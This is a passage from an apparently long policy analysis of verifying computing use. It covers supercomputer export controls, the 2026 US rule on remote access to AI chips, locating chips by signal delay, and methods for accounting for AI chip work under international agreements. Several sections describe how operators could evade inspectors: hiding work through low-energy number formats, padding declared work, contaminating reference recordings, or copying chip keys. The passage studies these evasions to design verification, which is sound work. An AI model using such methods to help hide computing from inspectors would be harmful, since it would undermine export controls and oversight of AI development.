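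That machine, a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, was never shipped. Officials in the George H. W. Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India withdrew. The institute would probably have been harder to check than the weather service. Forecasters run much the same programs every day, so an unfamiliar job stands out, whereas a research institute runs many kinds of programs for many different users.

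India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had been proved right, because a country's ability to build a weaker machine is no reason to sell it a better one. He had a point about the most advanced Crays, which were still far ahead of the Param. For verification, though, the outcome was worse than a sale, because India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without restriction and the United States had no right to see its logs.

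### Checks after shipment

In January 1996 the US government relaxed the controls. It measured computers' performance in *MTOPS*, millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which included China and Russia, an exporter could ship a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer without a licence. Shipments to a buyer involved in military or weapons work needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS upwards, and the exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had.

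*Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. It also reports that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

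Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government of every planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, which gave the government ten days to object. It also told the Commerce Department to carry out a *post-shipment verification*, a visit to the site, for each of these computers. But GAO found that the visits were of limited value because they verified where a computer was and not how its owner used it. An official could identify the computer by its serial number, but checking its past use required the logs and programs covered by the full safeguard plan, and computers that needed no licence generally came without such a plan.

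GAO's testimony *Export Controls* (1999) reported that Commerce had completed 104 visits and had not completed 286. Commerce called all 104 favourable, meaning that someone had seen the computer during a visit and that nothing was inconsistent with the licence or with the exception that had made one unnecessary. The 104 did not include the one visit that had apparently found a problem, two computers that might have gone to a military user, because Commerce was still investigating and had not finished that verification.

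Almost two thirds of the unvisited computers were in China, which had allowed no visits until it signed an understanding with the Commerce Department in June 1998, and some exports did not meet the terms of that understanding. The buyer's government had in effect chosen which computers the Americans could check. Clean results elsewhere gave no evidence about the computers in China, however many visits Commerce made. A random sample of 104 of the 390 computers would have given useful evidence about location. If ten of the 390 had been missing from their declared sites, the visits would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

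### When ordinary computers caught up

The thresholds also had to rise as computers got faster. The United States and Japan had agreed to apply safeguards to computers above 195 MTOPS. By 1993, according to Johnston, American workstations, engineers' powerful desktop machines, were reaching that limit. That autumn the Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer roughly tenfold, to 2,000 MTOPS, and within about two years officials were calling computers of 3,000 to 5,000 MTOPS "mid-range".

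Each increase spared inspectors from tracking office equipment, but it also released machines that had been sensitive a few years earlier and were still just as useful for designing weapons. A Department of Energy study that GAO cites concluded that India and Pakistan could make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests of May 1998, because they now had test data to work with. A personal computer was enough to design the simple bomb that a new nuclear state would probably build.

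Buyers could also get around a limit that applied to one machine at a time. They could add processor boards to some computers without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. They could *cluster* others, linking them to work on one problem, as the Param's designers had done. In theory, eight computers of 1,500 MTOPS could together reach 12,000 MTOPS, and none would have required a notice or a visit.

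A Stanford University study commissioned by the government concluded in 1995 that computers up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. According to the study, tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, and after about two years manufacturers might no longer know where their older machines were. GAO objected that the study gave no empirical evidence for this, and its own inquiries suggested that third-tier countries could not readily buy such machines from other suppliers without restrictions. The agencies GAO asked had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer, but they had visited few of the computers and would have had trouble detecting an upgrade.

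GAO's criticism of the study seems fair for 1998, but the controls were becoming harder to enforce. The Stanford researchers later suggested licensing each computer according to the highest performance it could reach after upgrades. That would have accounted for extra boards added after the sale, but a buyer could still have clustered several small machines.

### Renting chips in another country

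Since October 2022 the United States has steadily tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there sold computing to customers in China. Inspectors visiting after shipment would have found every chip where it was supposed to be. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

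A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reversed this. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the exporter has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. BIS decides on applications case by case. The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

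"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

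The rule seems to reflect earlier experience with clustering. The 12 million units can be in one data centre or spread over *linked data centres*, sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. Three unconnected data centres that each rented 700 H100s to a Chinese company would apparently stay under the threshold, although the company would have trouble using the chips together for one large training run.

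The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre with only European customers later starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese ones, it needs a licence for the chips it already has. Data centres that were already over the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days to get one.

### What the data centre tells the exporter

An exporter in California can't see who logs in to a data centre in Johor. Under the rule, it must therefore obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know that the sale is restricted. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)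 describes missing information more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, the exporter can't simply proceed with the sale when the data centre withholds information. Similarly, the rule for missing hours at power plants makes a gap in the record count against the operator.

A false answer is harder to deal with. The data centre supplies the evidence and knows which answer will get it the chips it wants, and the exporter wants the sale. In the 1990s exporters also had to judge their own customers, and some of their computers still reached Russian weapons laboratories. An exporter can at least look up who owns a data centre's customer in company registers that the data centre doesn't control, and a large customer would be hard to invent.

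Intermediaries make this much harder. Suppose a data centre rents 2,000 chips to a company in Singapore, which trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The data centre could truthfully declare a Singaporean customer. Holland & Knight notes that the rule covers this arrangement if the exporter has reason to know of it, and even covers a customer that provides finished models to a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing, and that existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to ask.

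BIS has also given some data centres a reason not to be frank about their customers. It says that its older controls already covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and that anyone who violated those controls should come forward. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice might now be admitting to a violation if it describes its customers accurately. BIS may be right about the law, but it would probably get better information if it promised not to punish data centres for past rentals they disclose.

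One exemption depends on what the chips do. Data centres need no licence for computing that they provide only for *commercial recommender systems*, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, as long as someone files a report. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exemption does not cover systems that include generative models, which produce text or images. Both kinds of software can run on the same chips, and customer records would not show which kind ran. An operator could therefore report a training run as recommendation work, just as he could log forbidden work on machine 4 as calibration.

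### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

Smugglers take some chips to China instead of the data centre named on their export papers. Location checks are meant to catch this. The most promising kind uses the time a signal takes to travel to estimate where a chip is.

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore. A trusted server in the same city sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second, and the signal has to go there and back. So

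distance to the chip ≤ 300,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

If the response takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and signing takes time. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to respond.

The operator can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so he can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the server, but an answer that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 6,000 km away or from one in the next room on a congested network. Someone would have to run servers near every region with many chips, and honest operators with slow connections would need another way to prove where their chips are.

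Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that operators could route location signals through proxies or disable them fairly easily. Proxies do defeat a check that relies on a computer's internet address, but they don't help against a timed signature, because passing the message on to a chip in Hong Kong only adds to the delay. To avoid that delay, the proxy would have to sign the number itself, which requires the chip's key. An operator who copied the key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, so the check depends on how well the hardware protects the key. If the operator disables the signal, the inspector knows to look for the chip, although it may be gone by then.

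Moving a server to another country and back takes many hours, so a few location checks a day at random times would leave little opportunity to do it unnoticed.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of this compulsory. It would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for detecting whether advanced chips sold abroad have ended up in countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

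The Act might not lead to timed signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals. If Commerce accepted company statements alone, it would again be relying on the operator's declaration.

The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also criticizes the inspections. The March text calls them "periodic", which does not require random dates or short notice, so a smuggler could have the right number of chips on site for each inspection. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing, though serial numbers would make it harder with chips than with uranium. Rehman also objects that Commerce would have up to a year after the Act passes to impose the requirement.

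The bill's supporters argue that chip smuggling is large-scale and that China depends on it. Asianet Newsable reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, pointed to March 2026 charges against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. His committee had concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips for its model. Location checks are well suited to detecting smuggling because a smuggled chip has to leave its declared site.

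The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him that the company could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this to reporters. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits. Eastland reports that Nvidia promoted this as new technology. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least where operators cooperate. It is less clear whether tracking works against an operator who tries to falsify the location data, since the software runs on machines that the operator controls.

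Hoefer also fears that tracking would put the costs on law-abiding companies while smugglers found ways around it, and that attackers could exploit the tracking features or learn where sensitive sites are. Exposing sites is a real danger, and Iran raised a similar objection to reporting where its uranium is. But a server check that only needs to confirm "within 600 km" would reveal much less than a satellite positioning device, so the risk depends heavily on how the check is designed.

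His best argument is that a chip's location reveals little by itself about who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and it would answer the server equally fast either way. He would prefer that governments watch who buys chips and how they use them. The November rule does part of this by having data centres declare their customers. A location check could help by confirming that a data centre really has the chips those customers are said to use. Neither the declaration nor the location check would show whether 2,000 chips in Singapore were used last month to recommend products to shoppers or to train a model. For that, inspectors would have to measure how much computing the chips did, or have a device record the work as it happened.

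## Accounting for the use of AI chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out in some detail how inspectors might establish what work a set of AI chips did. They are concerned only with large-scale work, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They leave smaller jobs alone, partly because checking those would mean intruding on ordinary computers. Within that limit, they want inspectors to be able to establish four things:

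- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The operator has no undeclared data centres, or scattered chips, that add up to large-scale computing.

Inspectors test whether a declaration is correct by checking that the declared work happened, and whether it is complete by looking for undeclared work or data centres. Whether the work obeyed the rules needs a separate check, since a company could truthfully declare that it trained a model on forbidden data and hope that nobody noticed. An operator who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the weakest, so Baker and colleagues rate a whole system by its weakest check.

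They propose six *layers* of verification. Each would cover all four points on its own, so that the others remain if one fails.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records that the chip keeps of its own work | Researchers have often broken such features, and the inspector may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
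| Analogue sensors | Power draw and other physical measurements, plus re-running of declared work | Imprecise, and some of the analysis is an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who decide to report a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who give something away | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

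The six layers are probably not fully independent. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying all need somebody who knows about the violation, so a government might defeat all three by keeping the team small and closely watched. That would be hard with models as large as today's. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. But Baker and colleagues expect teams to shrink if AI takes over more of the engineering. Governments could still set up the personnel layers soon, whereas many of the technical ones rely on devices that nobody has yet built or tested against a determined opponent.

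### Chips and uranium

Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than other inputs to AI, such as electricity, training data or researchers, because high-end AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space. Electricity has many other uses, and a dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk.

Uranium suits accounting for similar reasons. It is physical, few companies can process it, and most people have no use for it. Chips are even easier to count because they come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas uranium can stick to the inside of pipes.

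Using AI chips leaves less physical evidence than enriching uranium does. Inspectors could weigh South Africa's highly enriched uranium years after the plant had made it, but a chip that has spent a month training a forbidden model is physically much the same as one that spent the month recommending products to shoppers. The only product of the training is a file. The operator must keep a copy to use the model, but can encrypt it, move it abroad in seconds or delete it before an inspection.

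A chip can also be misused repeatedly. A stolen 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough for about one bomb, but 1,000 hidden chips supply another 720,000 chip-hours every month until they wear out. Inspectors therefore need two balances, one for the chips and another for the hours they ran.

### A balance of chip-hours

*Compute accounting* means checking that declared work explains the computing that a set of chips did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud provider could use to work out how much computing each customer had:

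operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

An inspector can check most of these terms. She can count the chips and use an electricity meter on each server to see when the chips were active. She can also test their peak speed against that of chips she knows, in case the maker is understating it to help the operator.

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak rate that operators achieve, is much harder to determine. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Baker and colleagues put utilization anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software. The usual measure is *model FLOP utilization* (MFU), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. MFU counts only the operations a model needs, not any that the chip repeats.

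The simplest of the three balances that Baker and colleagues describe assumes that the operator ran the declared work efficiently. The inspector picks a value for MFU and calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

Suppose an operator's 10,000 chips were active for a whole 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. The operator declares 10^25 operations.

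| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.56 million | 1.64 million | 23% |
| 40% | 6.94 million | 0.26 million | 4% |
| 35% | 7.94 million | −0.74 million | −10% |

In the last row, the declared work would have needed more hours than the chips ran, so either the assumption is too low or the operator has exaggerated the work.

Now suppose the operator is honest, and his chips averaged 38.6% of their peak, the rate needed to perform 10^25 operations in 7.2 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumes 50% will think that the equivalent of 2,300 chips did something else all month. The operator can't easily disprove this false alarm, since his only defence is that his software is slower than she thinks.

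A dishonest operator could file the same declaration, and the log and the count of chip-hours would also be the same. If his software actually reaches 50%, he finishes the declared work in 5.56 million chip-hours and has 1.64 million left, enough for about 3 × 10^24 hidden operations. An inspector who assumes 40% finds only 4% of the chip-hours unexplained and will probably not investigate.

The hidden run would use three times as many operations as the strictest limit on training allows in four proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects these limits, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

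Changing the assumed MFU by ten points moved the unexplained share by 19 points, whereas the standard for a large reprocessing plant is a measurement error of 1%. Collecting more months of data wouldn't remove the error, because a wrong MFU biases every month's estimate in the same way. The problem also grows with the size of the operator, as it does at large nuclear plants. For a company with a million chips, an unexplained 4% is 40,000 chips.

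Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector assume a high MFU, so that an operator with unusually efficient software can't finish its declared work early and secretly use the spare chip time. To limit false alarms, the inspector could base the figure on what others have achieved with similar work (about 50% is common for training) or on a theoretical model of the job. She could also help an inefficient operator reach that figure, but this would mean sharing know-how, which a rival government might resist. Some operators also have good reasons to be inefficient. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to answer quickly may have to let its chips do less work per second than they could.

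### Estimating operations from electricity

An inspector could measure electricity use instead of guessing the MFU. Dividing the total energy used by the energy each operation needs gives the number of operations.

That total includes repeated operations. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so the chips do more operations than the model needs. Suppose an operator declares 10^25 operations but the power readings imply 1.3 × 10^25. Repeating 30% of the declared operations would account for the difference, but if the operator repeated none, he has hidden 3 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cap the share of repeated operations. Banning them would make training considerably less efficient but would hardly affect inference, which normally has none.

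The larger difficulty is that operations differ greatly in how much energy they use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, because 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit. The values in the calculation also made nearly a twofold difference, since multiplying by zero, for example, switches few transistors.

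An operator can exploit this by running his declared work on numbers that need little energy and spending what he saves on hidden work. The meter then shows the total that an honest operator with more demanding data would have used. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on how much he could hide, as a share of everything the chip could do in the declared format:

β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

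Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest energy per declared operation are *r*_high and *r*_low, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *b* covers uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle, and γ is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden format than in the declared one. The expression with *b* gives the amount of hidden work that the spare energy could power, and the other expression gives the amount that would fit into the spare time.

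For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the measurements gave 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for a declared operation and 0.51 for a hidden one, with *b* about 0.26 and γ equal to 2. The operator can hide most when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, and (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

An inspector who has only a power meter and knows the declared format can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit work runs twice as fast. This is a worst case that perhaps no real program could reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also wrote programs that hid work in this way, and one hid 41% of capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

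The inspector can do much better if she knows more:

| What she knows as well | Hidden work she can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Also that any hidden work resembles two AI workloads that the team tested | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was never cold during the period | 5.9% |

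The 34% limit depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chip, which no inspector can yet observe reliably. Without it, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100%. The 34% also relies on an assumed difference between the inspector's chips and the operator's. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but the team did not compare different models of chip. Lowering the limit to 7.1% requires an assumption about work that the inspector has by definition never seen. All the readings came from the chip's own energy counter, which an inspector couldn't trust in practice.

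Even 5.9% would be a lot in a large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that this figure holds for the 10,000 chips in the example, but if it did, it would leave room for about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in a month.

### Recognising work by its electrical signature

The remaining balance also counts chip-hours, but an hour counts as explained only if the chip's physical behaviour matched the declared work. A chip's current rises and falls differently during training and inference because they put different demands on it. The inspector records the current patterns while the operator does permitted work, and later looks for patterns that differ from them.

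Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one Nvidia H200 with a probe clamped around its power cable. He trained a detector only on permitted activity (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle), with no examples of AI training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

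These results are much better than those from the power totals, but the false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. With so little inference, the data can't rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour while the chip is serving users. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and disguises that were not designed to fool this detector.

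The method depends on the reference recordings, which the inspector has to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because the error is harder to notice. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would have suggested that it worked. Inspectors would have to make sure that the operator can't train anything while they record, and then test the detector with disguised training of their own.

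They would also need recordings from several days, because with a short reference recording from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. A company that serves many models would need recordings of each kind of work. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, since the detector reacted just as strongly to work unrelated to AI.

Putting a probe on every chip would take millions of probes, so inspectors might prefer to measure a whole building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. An operator could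 blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the inspector would still catch at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well, and at worst more than tripled it. But all the power data were synthetic, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

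Baker and colleagues raise another possible attack, though they don't know whether it is feasible. An operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours without changing the work's signature. The operator could then use the saved hours for something else and report them as part of the declared work.

### Re-running declared work

A balance of operations is reliable only if the declared total is accurate. If an operator did 7 × 10^24 operations of permitted work but declared 10^25, a count of chip-hours would not reveal that he had added 3 × 10^24 to hide other work. The inspector therefore has to check that the declared work happened, which she can do by repeating some of it.

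During training, developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at that point. The inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether this reproduces the later one. For inference, she reruns a random sample of prompts and compares the answers with the recorded ones. As with a mailbox declaration, the operator has to commit to his records before she chooses what to check.

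The inspector can use the sampling formula to estimate how long this would take. Suppose the 10^25 operations fall into 1,000 segments between checkpoints, and 50 of them are false. For a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, she again needs 59 checks, which would take 1,000 chips at 40% MFU about 17 days. If the operator saves checkpoints ten times as often, and 500 of the 10,000 shorter segments are false, she needs 60 checks, which would take the same chips about 42 hours. More frequent checkpoints shorten the inspection, but the operator has to store them all.

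An inspector who has the actual code and data can learn much more than she could from a meter. If the operator logged a training run as "calibration", the inspector would see a training program, unless the operator invented a calibration program that really produces the recorded results.

However, rerunning an honest operator's computation may not reproduce the results exactly. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do many additions in parallel and may not always do them in the same order. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, and every later word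 may then differ.

Baker and colleagues list other causes. The software may choose words partly at random, and some models send a prompt through different parts of the network depending on which other users' prompts arrive at the same moment. The first is easily fixed by recording the random numbers, and the second by rerunning whole batches of prompts together. Whole-number arithmetic largely avoids the rounding problem, and Google reports that it trained the first Gemini model on fully deterministic equipment. Random hardware faults matter less. The studies Baker and colleagues cite found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of running, which would be fewer than one in the example's whole month.

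Other researchers have tried to solve this for ordinary chips. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual way, repeats the calculation in a fixed order before releasing the text, and rolls back if the two results disagree. It can limit this check to requests that need it, such as audits. *DiFR* (2025) leaves the operator's system unchanged. The checker replays the inference with the same random numbers and looks for differences too large to be noise. This exposed even subtle changes to a model's setup in experiments, but the experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

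For training, Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, though they note that the experiments were limited. The energy the work uses also seems fairly repeatable, judging by measurements from A100s that agreed to within 2–3%.

An operator could prepare a false record that passes verification. It could join pieces of different training runs, so that only the few joins are false and a random sample would probably miss them. The remedy is to run a test that needs little computation on every segment, instead of a more demanding test on a few. The operator could also write "training" code that simply copies in numbers calculated earlier. Or it could pad the reported work by claiming to have run the same job twice or by including calculations that affect nothing. Padding is the most useful of these tricks against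 compute accounting, and Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations especially hard to detect.

Inspectors can narrow the operator's options by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data. They could also require the work to match fingerprints of the data that entered and left the data centre, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. But a random order is impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it goes. If a limit on pretraining leads developers to shift their computing towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears, re-running will become less reliable for a growing share of the work inspectors need to check.

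Re-running also exposes the operator's most valuable secrets. The operator is unlikely to send its model to a rival government, so the work has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspector would supply and guard the chips, and the operator would control what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this very difficult. Users' prompts are another problem, because some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep them. Storing the prompts would cost little (Baker and colleagues estimate at most 0.01% of the cost of processing them), but those customers may not agree to it.

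If some chip-hours remain unexplained after all this, Baker and colleagues would have the inspector begin with questions and a closer investigation, and move on to temporary shutdowns or partial penalties only if those fail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is stricter. It would require operators to switch off any chips for which the available methods can't give enough assurance, and inspectors to confirm that the chips stay off. Confirming this would be much easier than verifying what the chips computed, but even honest operators would have to switch off chips when inspectors were too uncertain about their use. With methods as imprecise as today's, that might mean a great many chips.

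### Counting the chips

None of these balances includes a chip that the inspector doesn't know about. She can draw up an ordinary material balance for the chips themselves. Suppose a company's suppliers sold it 10,400 chips, and it declares 10,000 in its racks and 250 returned as faulty, which leaves 150 missing. As with fuel assemblies, the difference should be exactly zero, so she can ask about every missing chip. The count is reliable only if nobody can copy or swap the serial numbers.

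Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a violator may not need a large building. The supply chain is narrow enough to watch because TSMC makes most of the chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

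Chips that companies bought before an agreement began are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for a hundred clusters the size of the one in the example. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that held only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres.

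Satellites can help find the rest, mainly because chips produce so much heat. This table gives sizes as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Chips | Power | What the cooling looks like from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

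In a 2025 test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program searching satellite images found every known data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to determine the detection limit precisely, and an intelligence agency could probably do better, but the physical reason for the limit is sound.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. If the utility gives an inspector its records, she could use them to list places worth visiting, but she could seldom tell from them which of those places has AI chips.

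All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures only as a supplement, because a government could put its chips underground or inside another kind of building. But the builders, electricians and suppliers it needed would know about the site, and any of them might talk.

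The amount of computing that matters is also likely to shrink, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in twenty years as it is now. Better training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability, so a hidden site that is too small to matter when an agreement begins could be large enough a few years later without adding any chips. Newer chips also fit more computing into a smaller building.

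## Devices that would record AI chip use

Inspectors would have less to estimate if something recorded the chips' work as it happened. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed building the recorder into the chip itself. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2022.)

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so a training run spreads it over many chips. Each chip holds a slice of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would pause the chip at random moments, copy the slice to the operator's storage and compute the slice's hash. The hash would stay on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server that the inspector trusts. The operator would also have to keep a *training transcript* of each run's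 data, settings and checkpoints.

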